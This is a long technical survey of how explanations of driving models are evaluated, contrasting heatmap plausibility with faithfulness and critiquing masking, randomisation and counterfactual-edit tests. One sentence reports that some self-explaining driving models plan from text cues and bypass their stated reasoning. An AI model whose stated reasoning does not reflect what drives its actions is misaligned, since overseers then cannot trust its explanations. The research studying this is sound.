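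Their example is a model that sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on, even though braking causes the light. It makes few errors on recorded data. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A second model, trained with the dashboard hidden, has to use the pedestrian as its cue to brake, and it drives well.

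Two explanation methods might produce different heatmaps for the first model. The faithful heatmap is red over the dashboard light, and drivers would probably rate it 1 out of 5. The unfaithful one is red over the pedestrian and would get a 5. A team that chose its explanation method by these ratings would discard the heatmap that reveals the model's fault.

The dashboard light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in simple control tasks and video games. They put a small symbol on the screen to show the player's previous action. In Pong, the network trained with the symbol predicted held-out expert moves better than the one trained without it, but scored worse when it played.

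An earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, which used a realistic video game, shows the same pattern. A model that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove worse. It covered less distance (145 units against 269), needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3), and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision counts varied a great deal. The model had probably learned to continue whatever the expert had just been doing, which the path revealed.

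Later work has found more such shortcuts. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the inertia problem, in which a model given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It calls this family of shortcuts "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) adds dependence on the target point, the location the car has to reach. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes retraining to remove false associations. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) finds that some models that explain themselves in words also plan from cues in their text input and bypass their stated reasoning.

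A heatmap drawn over the camera image cannot show how much a model relies on the car's own motion. According to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), common designs give the planning part of the model direct access to that motion, so it can largely ignore the scene. If the software rescales each heatmap so that its highest score is red, some object will be red even when the image hardly affected the plan, and drivers may well agree that this object matters.

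A good driving score does not rule out such shortcuts either. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) built a planner that receives no camera images of the current scene. It gets the car's motion, a navigation command and stored features from earlier drives at the same place. The stored features reveal the road layout but not the current traffic. On the NAVSIMv1 benchmark, this planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the original planner with cameras and 72.9 for the planner with neither cameras nor stored features.

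The original planner may still use its cameras to follow the traffic, because the version without them was retrained to work from memory. But its score of 93.7 doesn't prove that it does. The result also depends on the benchmark, since Löwens and colleagues found much larger performance losses on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, where the planner's actions affect what happens next. Anyone who argues from a high score that a model resembles a driver therefore has to check whether the benchmark requires the model to react to traffic.

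A more direct approach is to compare *M* with a standard for what should matter. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *CADET* for SparseDrive, a planner that keeps a separate internal record of each road user it detects. In 81 frames, they erased one record at a time and measured how far the planned trajectory moved. In place of *H*, they used a rule based on each road user's position, speed and type to determine whether it could physically affect the plan.

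On average, relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones, so the planner mostly relied on relevant road users. But the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on a relative scale, about as much as the average relevant one (0.046). Guo and colleagues take this as evidence of occasional severe confusion. That is probably too strong, because they compare the maximum of roughly 40 irrelevant road users per frame with an average. Their rule also treats vehicles beside or behind the car as irrelevant, although a driver who is about to change lanes would consider them relevant.

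Still, the audit shows why an average is not enough. A faithful heatmap of SparseDrive would look right in most frames, but an engineer needs to see the few where it would look wrong.

### Experiments that measured both

The best evidence on how the two properties relate in road scenes comes from *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by a Hong Kong group that includes Antoni Chan and Janet Hsiao. The group studied two networks that detect vehicles and people, Yolo-v5s and Faster R-CNN, and trained both on BDD-100K, the source of the Nagoya group's images.

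The human judgements came from the recorded gaze of people searching street scenes for vehicles. Forty-nine people viewed one set of 160 images, and 27 viewed a second set. Plausibility was the correlation between a heatmap and the combined gaze map. Faithfulness was measured by either deleting the highest-scoring parts of an image step by step or inserting them into a black image, and recording how the detector's confidence changed.

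They then asked whether the images with more plausible heatmaps were also the ones with more faithful heatmaps:

| Detector | Faithfulness test | Correlation with plausibility | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Insertion | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Faster R-CNN | Deletion | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| Yolo-v5s | Insertion | 0.18 | < 0.001 |
| Yolo-v5s | Deletion | −0.03 | 0.53 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that higher plausibility generally goes with higher faithfulness under the insertion test. This is correct as a general trend, but even the largest correlation accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation. An engineer who knows that a heatmap matches human gaze therefore knows almost nothing about whether that heatmap is faithful.

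However, Liu and colleagues also found that the human gaze maps were in most cases more faithful to the detectors than the computed heatmaps on the insertion test, even though the viewers knew nothing about the detectors. The researchers suggest that people and detectors use similar features to find vehicles and that existing explanation methods capture these features poorly.

They used this to build HAG-XAI, a method that adjusts eight parameters until a heatmap resembles human gaze. For the detectors, it raised the correlation with gaze to about 0.7 and improved faithfulness, except under the deletion test for Faster R-CNN. For two networks that classify photographs of single objects, it raised plausibility but slightly lowered faithfulness in most cases.

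Part of the improvement for detectors may have little to do with human knowledge. HAG-XAI can blur the heatmap, and Liu and colleagues report that for Yolo-v5s, blurring alone raised the correlation with gaze from 0.36 to 0.67 and the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.081. The full method reached 0.69 and 0.084, so blurring accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Gaze maps are also blurred, so any smooth heatmap resembles them more. With a smooth heatmap, the insertion test also adds whole pieces of a car, which a detector can recognise more easily than scattered pixels. Plausibility and faithfulness may thus have risen together because smooth heatmaps score higher on both tests.

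For Faster R-CNN, blurring improved the insertion score but worsened the deletion score. Liu and colleagues distrust the deletion score for this detector because its heatmaps are fragmented. They may be right, but *M* still has no single agreed measure, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different criteria can rank the same explanations differently.

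*H* and *M* help explain the contrast between detectors and classifiers. People had drawn boxes around the vehicles in the detectors' training data, which pushes *M* towards the places where people look. A classifier receives only a label for the whole image, so it can use the background. The Nagoya group's driving models are more like the classifiers, because they learn from three yes-or-no labels per clip, which don't identify the object that decides the answer. The classifier result, which is less encouraging, is therefore probably the better guide to driving decisions.

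The journal version, *Human attention guided explainable artificial intelligence for computer vision models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adds a measure of trust and reports that HAG-XAI increased users' trust for both kinds of network, even though faithfulness fell for the classifiers. Users could not notice this loss because they could see the heatmap and the photograph but not what the network had used.

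Agreement also depends on which human task supplies *H*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystify Deep-learning AI for Object Detection using Human Attention Data*, recorded gaze while people looked for objects, explained why an object belonged to its category, or viewed photographs freely. They compared these gaze maps with heatmaps from different layers of Yolo-v5s. For the later layers, the average correlation was 0.36 with gaze from the search task and 0.19 with gaze from free viewing. For earlier layers, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.21. With the later-layer heatmaps, a researcher could nearly double the agreement score by switching from free viewing to search, without learning anything new about whether the heatmaps are faithful.

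Agreement also depends on which people are compared with the model. *Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios* found that Yolo-v5s is more similar to people who concentrate their gaze than to people who explore the scene. The people who concentrated their gaze also performed better.

In road scenes, *M* is always an estimate. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, avoided part of this problem by creating the shortcuts themselves. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and, in one version, added a coloured square in the corner that usually indicated the type of clothing. They then used several training methods meant to make networks rely on the clothing.

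Training methods that acted on the explanation increased the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer matched the clothing, they improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background removed, which changes what the network can learn from, improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Acting on the explanation therefore moved *E* towards *H* much more clearly than it moved *M*. Dembinsky and colleagues also found that neither greater plausibility nor greater robustness reliably came with higher fidelity.

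### Why human judgement still matters

Faithfulness alone does not make a good explanation, however. A printout of all the network's weights and calculations would be perfectly faithful but would explain nothing to a driver. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Comprehensive Evaluation* that an account too complicated for people to understand doesn't qualify as an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a similar case, in which one network describes a model's internal state in text and another reconstructs the state from that text. The text could become a code that allows perfect reconstruction but that people can't understand.

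This is a good argument for testing whether people can follow an explanation, but not for testing whether they agree with it. Drivers reject a heatmap that highlights a shop sign because they understand that it marks the sign as important to the model.

Pinto and Paquette blur this difference in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024). They argue that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, and that an implausible explanation can't be intelligible. By that standard, the shop-sign heatmap would be useless. Yet they also say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model. The second claim is better, and it holds only if people can understand an explanation they disagree with.

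Interpreting low agreement also requires evidence that the explanation is faithful. Suppose tests on the model show that *E* correlates with *M* at 0.95, and drivers' judgements correlate with *E* at only 0.2. The bound then puts the correlation between drivers' judgements and *M* between −0.12 and 0.50, so the model weighs the scene differently from the drivers. If the correlation between *E* and *M* were unknown, the same low score could result from a model that differs from drivers or from an unfaithful explanation, and an engineer wouldn't know which to fix.

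Even then, the disagreement may not come from an error in the model. Drivers may name the car they would watch when another object determines which actions are available, or they may be wrong about what matters. Researchers can find out by changing the disputed feature and checking whether the model makes mistakes, as Shi and colleagues did with their red circles. The heatmap that prompted that test marked a reflection on a building, so a driver would probably have found it unconvincing.

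## Testing faithfulness separately

A faithfulness test is run on the model itself and needs no human judges. For heatmaps, the usual test is masking, which covers the parts of an image marked important and measures how much the model's answers change. In *Comprehensive Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues applied this test to the same 12 sets of explanations that their five drivers judged. The object-level explanations ranked first for all three networks, but the test may favour them for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

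### The masking test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on each original image and record its three answers.
2. Cover the most important *a* percent of each image with grey, going by the explanation's scores.
3. Run the model on the covered images.
4. Compute the macro F1 between the new answers and the original ones.
5. Repeat for other values of *a*, plot the results and take the area under the curve.

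If *m*_a(*x*) is image *x* with its top *a* percent covered, and *l* is the largest share covered, then

*g*(*a*) = macro F1 between *f*(*m*_a(*x*)) and *f*(*x*), over all images *x*

area = ∫₀^l *g*(*a*) d*a*

Covering what the model relies on should change its answers early, so a smaller area under the F1 curve means greater faithfulness. For example, if F1 falls in a straight line from 1 with nothing covered to 0.4 with 60 percent covered, its average is 0.7 and the area is 0.7 × 60 = 42.

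The reference answers come from the model, not from the dataset's labels, so the test also works when the model is wrong about the scene.

However, macro F1 changes only when an answer flips. In the invented outputs for the yellow-line street, covering the car ahead changed the three outputs by 0.55 in total, but none crossed 0.5, so no answer flipped. Covering the line raised the output for steering left from 0.10 to 0.55, which flipped that answer. An explanation that correctly ranks the car first by total change would therefore look unfaithful at the first step. Recording the raw outputs as well would avoid this problem.

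The masking test also uses only the order of the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a measure called infidelity that uses their size too. It is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in the output. If the line scores 0.45 and a van scores 0.30, covering both should change the output by 0.75. The near-zero scores of the two cars that block the same lane would increase infidelity, because covering both cars has a large effect.

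### Comparing objects with pixels

Zhang and colleagues compare pixel-level and object-level explanations only when both cover the same share of the image. A pixel-level explanation can be set to cover exactly 10 percent, or 11, but an object-level explanation covers whole boxes, so adding the next object might raise its covered area from 13 percent to 20. In their example, the top three objects fill 23 percent of the frame, so the researchers also cover the 23 percent of pixels that the pixel-level explanation ranks highest.

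Object masks provide results only at certain areas. To fill the gaps, the researchers fit a curve with Gaussian process regression, which interpolates between data points and estimates how uncertain the curve is. They stop at 60 percent because the objects cover no more than that. These are the resulting areas:

| Network | Object-level | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Saliency | Object-level lead |
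|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 41.10 | 32.01 | 44.27 | 1.07 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 47.30 | 42.18 | 46.37 | 2.17 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.64 | 38.97 | 39.37 | 5.23 |

Zhang and colleagues report the leads as percentages, but the leads are differences in area, and an area is F1 multiplied by percentage points of the image. Dividing each lead by the width of the range, 1 to 60 percent, gives an average difference in F1 of about 0.02 for LRCN-18, 0.04 for LRCN-50 and 0.09 for 3D-CNN. For LRCN-18, the choice of pixel-level method matters much more than the choice between objects and pixels, because the areas for integrated gradients and saliency differ by 12.26.

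Drivers rated saliency highest of the three pixel-level heatmap methods on every network, although it was the least faithful on two of them. On LRCN-50, integrated gradients was the most faithful but got the lowest rating. The ratings were close enough that the ranking could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that drivers can pick out the more faithful heatmap.

The equal-area comparison has a weakness too, because only crowded scenes have enough objects to cover 55 percent of the image, whereas a pixel-level mask can cover that much of any scene, including an empty road. Towards the right of the plot, the object-level curve therefore describes only crowded streets, while the pixel-level curves describe all streets. To fix this, the researchers could match each object mask with a pixel-level mask that covers the same share of the same image, then compare the two results.

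Masks of equal area can also reduce accuracy by different amounts. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of mask that contain no information about the model, one made of randomly scattered pixels and the other of a single random rectangle. They retrained a network on bird photographs with half of each image removed. Its accuracy was 71 percent with scattered pixels and 28 percent with rectangles, presumably because a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

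Object-level masks consist of rectangles, while saliency and integrated gradients tend to produce scattered pixels. Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain their networks, and scattered grey pixels can badly disrupt a network that has never seen them, so it is unclear which explanations benefited from the shape of their masks. Repeating the test with the object boxes in random positions would show how much of the effect comes from grey rectangles alone.

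### The circularity problem

Occlusion and the masking test both cover objects with grey and measure how the model's output changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that covering the top object "will naturally cause the big change". They conclude that occlusion is well suited to fidelity, but the overlap is also a reason to distrust the result.

Suppose the network responds to a grey box at the edge of the lane as it would to the back of a lorry. Occlusion then gives the object under the box a high score, and the masking test confirms that score because it draws the same box again. Neither result shows that the network relied on the object. Comparing equal areas reduces the advantage of large boxes, which use up more of the permitted area, but it doesn't prevent this error.

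The circularity is only partial, because occlusion covers one object at a time, while the test covers several together and counts only flipped answers. If the objects' effects depend on each other, occlusion can still rank them poorly.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that the way a test removes features determines which explanation scores best for a linear model. The output of such a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, such as 3*x*₁ + *x*₂. Suppose *x*₁ = 0.2 and *x*₂ = 0.9. Setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 0.6 and setting *x*₂ to zero lowers it by 0.9, so *x*₂ matters more under this test. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by an average of 1.5 for *x*₁ and 0.5 for *x*₂, so *x*₁ matters more. Occlusion and integrated gradients are among the methods that get the best possible score when the test sets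 inputs to zero, and gradient saliency gets it when the test adds noise.

Driving networks are not linear, but the Nagoya results partly fit this pattern. Integrated gradients came closest to occlusion on two of the three networks, and saliency was never close. Image networks often receive pixel values with the average colour subtracted, which makes covering a patch with mid-grey nearly the same as setting its inputs to zero.

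Using a different fill can remove occlusion's advantage. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) used the ROAD test, which replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. On 1,000 photographs and a ResNet-50 network, occlusion scored 0.266, the worst of the seven established perturbation-based methods, while the best scored 0.148 (lower is better). The result may not carry over to road objects, because the explanations covered parts of ordinary photographs, but it shows that a method based on covering parts of the input doesn't always score best on tests that remove parts of it.

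The problem is becoming more common because researchers now build explanation methods to do well on these tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises heatmaps directly for the insertion test and for the deletion test, which is similar to the masking test. It evaluates them with two ways of altering pixels because the choice can affect the scores. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also trains on insertion and deletion, and adds other measures to check whether the improvement is an artefact of the training. One of these, ROAD, also removes pixels, so it is only partly independent.

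### Grey patches and retraining

A street with grey rectangles on it is unlike anything in the training data, so if the model's answers change, the cause may be the missing object or the unfamiliar image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much unfamiliar images can reduce accuracy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network recognised 76.68 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the original network failed largely because they were unfamiliar.

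The ROAR test (remove and retrain) removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from both the training and test images, trains a new network and measures how far accuracy falls. Gradient saliency and integrated gradients did no better on this test than a random ranking of pixels. If that also holds for driving models, outperforming these two methods is only weak evidence that an object-level explanation is faithful.

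BDD-3AA is small enough for retraining to be practical. Testing 12 sets of explanations at five sizes of covered area, with five training runs each, would take 300 runs on a few hundred clips. But retraining produces a different model. For example, the original network might use a shop sign to rule out steering left, and a faithful heatmap would mark the sign. With the sign removed, the new network can learn to use the yellow line instead, with little loss of accuracy. ROAR would then give a low score to a heatmap that was right about the original network. It mostly measures whether the marked pixels contain information that the rest of the image lacks.

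Blurring a heatmap can also improve its faithfulness score. Song and colleagues blurred heatmaps without using the model or the image, so the blurring could not add any information about the model. The blurred heatmaps still had better average scores in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD.

A more realistic fill avoids retraining. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD because it estimates the removed pixels from their neighbours, which keeps the image closer to the training data. Image-editing models go further and paint in a plausible background. But Picard and colleagues point out that a realistic fill can restore the feature it was meant to remove. Their example is a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the heatmap correctly marks the snow, the editing model replaces it with new snow, so the network's output doesn't change and the heatmap looks unfaithful.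 The same problem would arise with a driving model that relies on a wet road surface.

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 explanation methods with a range of fills, and the ranking in the deletion test depended heavily on the fill. The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but about 80 percent of its score came from images far from the training data. None of the existing fills both removed information well and kept the images close to the training data. They therefore generated a fill for each network by searching for an image that produces no activity just before the network's final layer. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

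They also found that networks often classify an image with high confidence even when it contains only fill. Driving researchers can easily check for this by giving the model an all-grey frame. If it predicts that accelerating is available and steering is not, covering an image may push the model towards those predictions whatever the grey hides. The area then depends partly on how often the model made the same predictions for the original images.

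Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat masking scores as complementary evidence rather than a definitive measure, because the fill, the regions and the order of removal can all change the result. This seems right for driving too. A lead that remains when the fill is grey, blur or inpainting is much more convincing than one measured with grey alone.

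### Randomising the weights

Another check changes the model instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

The heatmaps from gradient saliency and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, produced almost the same heatmaps with random weights. These heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomisation scrambled the signs of the scores, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had lost their training, so a person could easily have thought the heatmap still explained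 something.

Later work has made the test look less decisive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that if a photograph contains a single object, a saliency map for a random network may highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. They made images that paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so the method passed the test. Street scenes contain many objects, so the test should be more informative for driving models than for models that classify photographs of single objects.

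Even a heatmap of pure random noise passes the randomisation test easily, because it looks different every time, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They also found that guided backpropagation, which does badly on randomisation, clearly beat plain gradients on a test that covers parts of the image. Randomising a few layers may hardly change the output of a network with skip connections, which carry information past a layer unaltered, and a faithful heatmap should then hardly change either. The Nagoya networks use ResNets, which have these connections, so a test on them should randomise every layer.

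Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages each heatmap over many slightly noisy copies of the image, usually 50, before comparing. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes:

score = (disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before

They calculate disorder as the entropy of the heatmap's scores. None of the ten explanation methods they tested was consistently best across datasets and networks.

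The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the conclusion. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which explains a classifier of medical images, one type of heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 between its versions before and after randomisation, which suggests a clear failure, but the highest-scoring tenths of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth heatmaps with no negative scores have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are.

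*Comprehensive Evaluation* does not include a randomisation test, although one would be particularly useful for object-level explanations. If large grey boxes disturb any network more than small ones, occlusion will rank the objects in much the same order for a random network as for the trained one. A researcher could check this by computing the rank correlation between the two lists of object scores. A correlation of 0.8 would suggest that box size explains much of the ranking, while one near zero would mostly rule that out.

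A high correlation would not show whether the explanations are faithful, because a well-trained driving model may really depend on large, nearby vehicles. The test therefore works best on scenes where a small object, such as a distant red light, determines the answer.

### Editing the scene

A counterfactual test is meant to show what the model would do if the scene were different. Removing a van and painting in an empty lane comes closer to this than covering the van with a grey box. Panda and colleagues used such edits to measure how far removing each object moved the trajectory that Alpamayo 1 planned.

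Their traffic-light results are useful because they partly avoid the problem of size. Removing a red light moved the planned trajectory by 0.76 metres on average, and removing a green one moved it by 0.23 metres. Red and green lights should be about equally large in the image, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. But the colour was identifiable for only 119 of the 531 lights.

An object's influence does not show that the model used it well. For 49.3 percent of the objects, removing the object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the one the human driver took. How far a removal moved the trajectory was also almost unrelated to whether the trajectory became more or less accurate.

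Changing an object without removing it gives even better control over size. Recolouring a traffic light, for example, changes its meaning but covers almost none of the image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a vision-language model to choose an edit for each scene from a fixed list. The edits include turning a green light red, adding or removing a pedestrian, and moving a stop sign. The researchers then trace the effect through the driving model's internal features to the planned trajectory. The fixed list makes the edits easy to check, but it can't reveal reliance on a cue that nobody thought to include, such as a shop sign.

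One can also search for an edit that changes the model's answer. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) presents work from Valeo that looks for small, meaningful changes to a scene, such as one that would make the left lane available. The slides include a study of a flawed model whose answer about turning right depended on obstacles on both sides of the road. None of the 20 people who saw no explanations discovered the flaw, compared with 65 percent of the 20 who saw edited scenes. The group that saw edited scenes also predicted the model's answers correctly 70 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the other group.

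A later method, GIFT, collects many of these edits, has a language model propose general explanations and tests each one with new edits. Three of the proposed causes of "cannot turn right" had effects of 51, 45 and 27 percent, on a scale where 100 is a perfect causal effect. Researchers can test other proposals, such as wet roads or many buildings, in the same way instead of accepting them because they sound reasonable.

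Edits need controls too, because an editing model may leave a shadow behind or alter the road next to the object. A researcher can estimate this error by repainting an equally large piece of irrelevant background and measuring how far the trajectory moves. If the driving model's outputs are random, running the unedited image twice with different seeds also helps. If those two trajectories differ by 0.3 metres on average, a 0.3-metre change after an edit does not show that the edited object had an effect.

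A researcher can test a heatmap against these edits by ranking the objects by how much removing each one changes the output, then correlating that ranking with the heatmap's. For a pixel-level heatmap, this requires adding up the scores inside each object's outline. This comparison is fairer to pixel-level methods than a test with grey boxes, but occlusion may still have some advantage because it also removes one object at a time.

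### Which tests support which claim

No single test is enough for every claim that researchers make about explanations of driving models:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Drivers agree with the explanation | Ratings, or importance judgements made before seeing the explanation |
| The explanation depends on what the model learned | A clear change in the ranking of features when all weights are random |
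| Covering the marked parts changes the model's answers more than covering other parts | A masking test that beats random masks of the same shape and area |
| The model uses a particular object | Realistic edits of that object, repeated over seeds, with background edits as a control |
| One method is more faithful than another | Masking tests on the same images and areas with several fills, plus a comparison with realistic edits |
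| The model relies on what drivers consider important | Drivers' own rankings compared with the effects of realistic edits |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that object-level explanations "genuinely outperform" pixel-level ones in both fidelity and persuasibility. Their masking test supports only the narrower claim that, for these three networks, covering objects with grey in the order given by occlusion changed the answers more than covering equal areas chosen by three pixel-level methods. The lead on 3D-CNN is large enough to justify following up with other fills and paired images, but the lead on LRCN-18 could easily disappear.

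A safety engineer who wants to know whether the model relies on the same objects as a driver can skip the heatmap and compare drivers' rankings of the objects with how much editing each one changes the model's output. This requires at least one edited image and one model run per object, so it suits an audit of selected scenes better than a display in a moving car.

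## Checking whether explanations persuade when the model is wrong

A safety driver or passenger sees the explanation while the car is moving, with no time to rank objects or edit images. The explanation can do the most harm when it looks sensible but the model is wrong. In *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models*, Zhang and colleagues therefore compared how convincing drivers found a model's heatmaps when the model was right and when it was wrong.

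### Four cases

They combine two yes-or-no questions, which gives four cases:

| | Heatmap persuades drivers | Heatmap does not persuade drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is right | Case 1: people trust a sound decision (high explainability) | Case 2: people distrust a sound decision (low explainability) |
| Prediction is wrong | Case 3: people trust a bad decision (low explainability) | Case 4: people see that something is wrong (high explainability) |

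On this view, persuasiveness should track correctness. A method whose heatmaps convinced drivers in every scene would fail whenever the model made a mistake.

Five licensed drivers gave the usual ratings from 1 to 5 without knowing what the model had predicted. They also labelled the available actions, and Zhang and colleagues required these labels to match the dataset's, reasoning that someone who misreads a scene isn't qualified to judge an explanation of it. This requirement probably removes many ambiguous scenes, where a model is also likely to go wrong. The model's remaining mistakes would then be clearer than those a passenger typically sees.

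Hiding the prediction keeps a bad decision from lowering the rating, but it also removes the best clue that something is wrong. On the street with the double yellow line, a heatmap that is red over the line looks sensible, but the same heatmap would alarm a driver who knew the model had predicted that steering left was available. The blind ratings show whether a heatmap fits the scene, but a heatmap can fit the scene without deceiving someone who can see what the car is doing. Showing the drivers the prediction afterwards and asking for a second rating would show how many case 3 heatmaps still convince them.

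### The deceptive level

To put a number on case 3, Zhang and colleagues define the deceptive level:

deceptive level = mean heatmap rating when the model is wrong / mean heatmap rating when the model is right

If a model's heatmaps average 3.6 when it is right and 2.7 when it is wrong, its deceptive level is 2.7 / 3.6 = 0.75. Lower values are better, and a value near 1 means drivers found the heatmaps about equally convincing either way.

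The ratio doesn't show how persuasive the heatmaps are overall. A second model with ratings of 2.4 and 1.8 also has a ratio of 0.75, although its heatmaps convinced hardly anyone even when the model was right.

It also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the researchers had numbered the same five options from 0 to 4. Every average would fall by one point, and the drivers' opinions would be unchanged:

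| Invented model | Rating when right | Rating when wrong | Deceptive level, scale 1–5 | Deceptive level, scale 0–4 | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.60 | 2.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| B | 2.40 | 1.80 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| C | 2.00 | 1.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Model C is the most deceptive of the three on one scale and the least deceptive on the other. The difference between the two averages ranks A first on both scales. Another option is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a heatmap for a right prediction gets a higher rating than one for a wrong prediction. It uses only the order of the ratings, so renumbering the scale has no effect. Whichever summary researchers choose, they should also report both averages.

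The two averages also come from different scenes, which is a more serious problem. Models tend to fail in crowded or badly lit streets, where drivers may rate any heatmap lower. Each model also fails in different scenes, so two models' deceptive levels can differ because of the scenes. The best comparison would use scenes that one model gets right and another gets wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether one mistake among the model's three answers per scene makes a prediction wrong. The number of wrong predictions limits the precision of the average for wrong predictions. With 25 wrong scenes and a standard deviation of one point between scenes, that average has a standard error of 0.2. For model A, this error alone puts a 95 percent margin of about 0.11 on either side of 0.75.

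### Did clutter hide the mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues compared four models built on the same ResNet-18 network. One was plain, one had an attention mechanism, and one combined attention with training to locate road objects. The fourth, the simplified model, was also trained to concentrate importance on a few objects. Its heatmaps were the most persuasive when its predictions were right, and it had the lowest deceptive level of the four.

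The first result could produce the second. If two models are both rated 2.7 when they are wrong, but one is rated 3.0 when right and the other 3.6, their deceptive levels are 0.90 and 0.75, even though their mistakes misled drivers equally. Multiplying a model's deceptive level by its rating for right predictions gives its rating for wrong ones, which is the number to compare.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to clutter. In their example, a distant vehicle on the right causes the model's wrong prediction. That vehicle is hard to pick out because the heatmap highlights many other objects, including a nearby vehicle on the left that any driver would consider important. Zhang and colleagues think people see the object they expected and stop looking.

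This is plausible, but the experiment didn't ask anyone to find the cause of a mistake. Cluttered heatmaps could also get decent ratings whether the model is right or wrong, because they nearly always mark something a driver agrees with. A heatmap that marks six of ten objects at random has a 60 percent chance of including the one a driver considers most important, while one that marks two has a 20 percent chance. To test the clutter explanation directly, researchers could show drivers a wrong prediction with its heatmap, ask which object caused the mistake, and check the answer by editing that object.

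The comparison with the plain model has an extra weakness because the plain model's heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, while the others came from attention. This doesn't affect the comparisons among the three attention models.

### The right car and the wrong judgement

Under the four-case table, a wrong prediction should come with an unconvincing heatmap. That holds if the model relied on the wrong things, but a model can also rely on the right thing and misjudge it. Suppose a van blocks the lane on the right, and the model relies heavily on the van but treats it as farther away than it is, so it predicts that steering right is available. A faithful heatmap is red over the van, and drivers rate it highly because the van is what matters. The table classes this as case 3, low explainability, even though the heatmap correctly shows what the model relied on.

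Some invented numbers show how much this can affect the deceptive level. Suppose a perfectly faithful method gets a 4 whenever the model relied on what drivers consider important and a 2 whenever it didn't. When the model is right, it relied on the right things 80 percent of the time, which gives an average of 3.6. If *s* is the share of its mistakes that are misjudgements of the right object, then

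deceptive level = (2 + 2*s*) / 3.6

With *s* at 0.35, the result is 0.75. With *s* at 0.8, it is 1, the value for heatmaps that are equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong. The explanation method was perfect in both cases, so the difference comes only from the kind of mistake the model made.

Conversely, the table can penalize a faithful explanation. When the imitation-learning model that relies on the dashboard light brakes correctly, a heatmap that highlights the light is faithful but falls under case 2.

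An unfaithful method can score very well on this measure. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlights a car when the model is right and a patch of sky when it is wrong, would have a very low deceptive level. The measure therefore needs to be paired with a faithfulness test.

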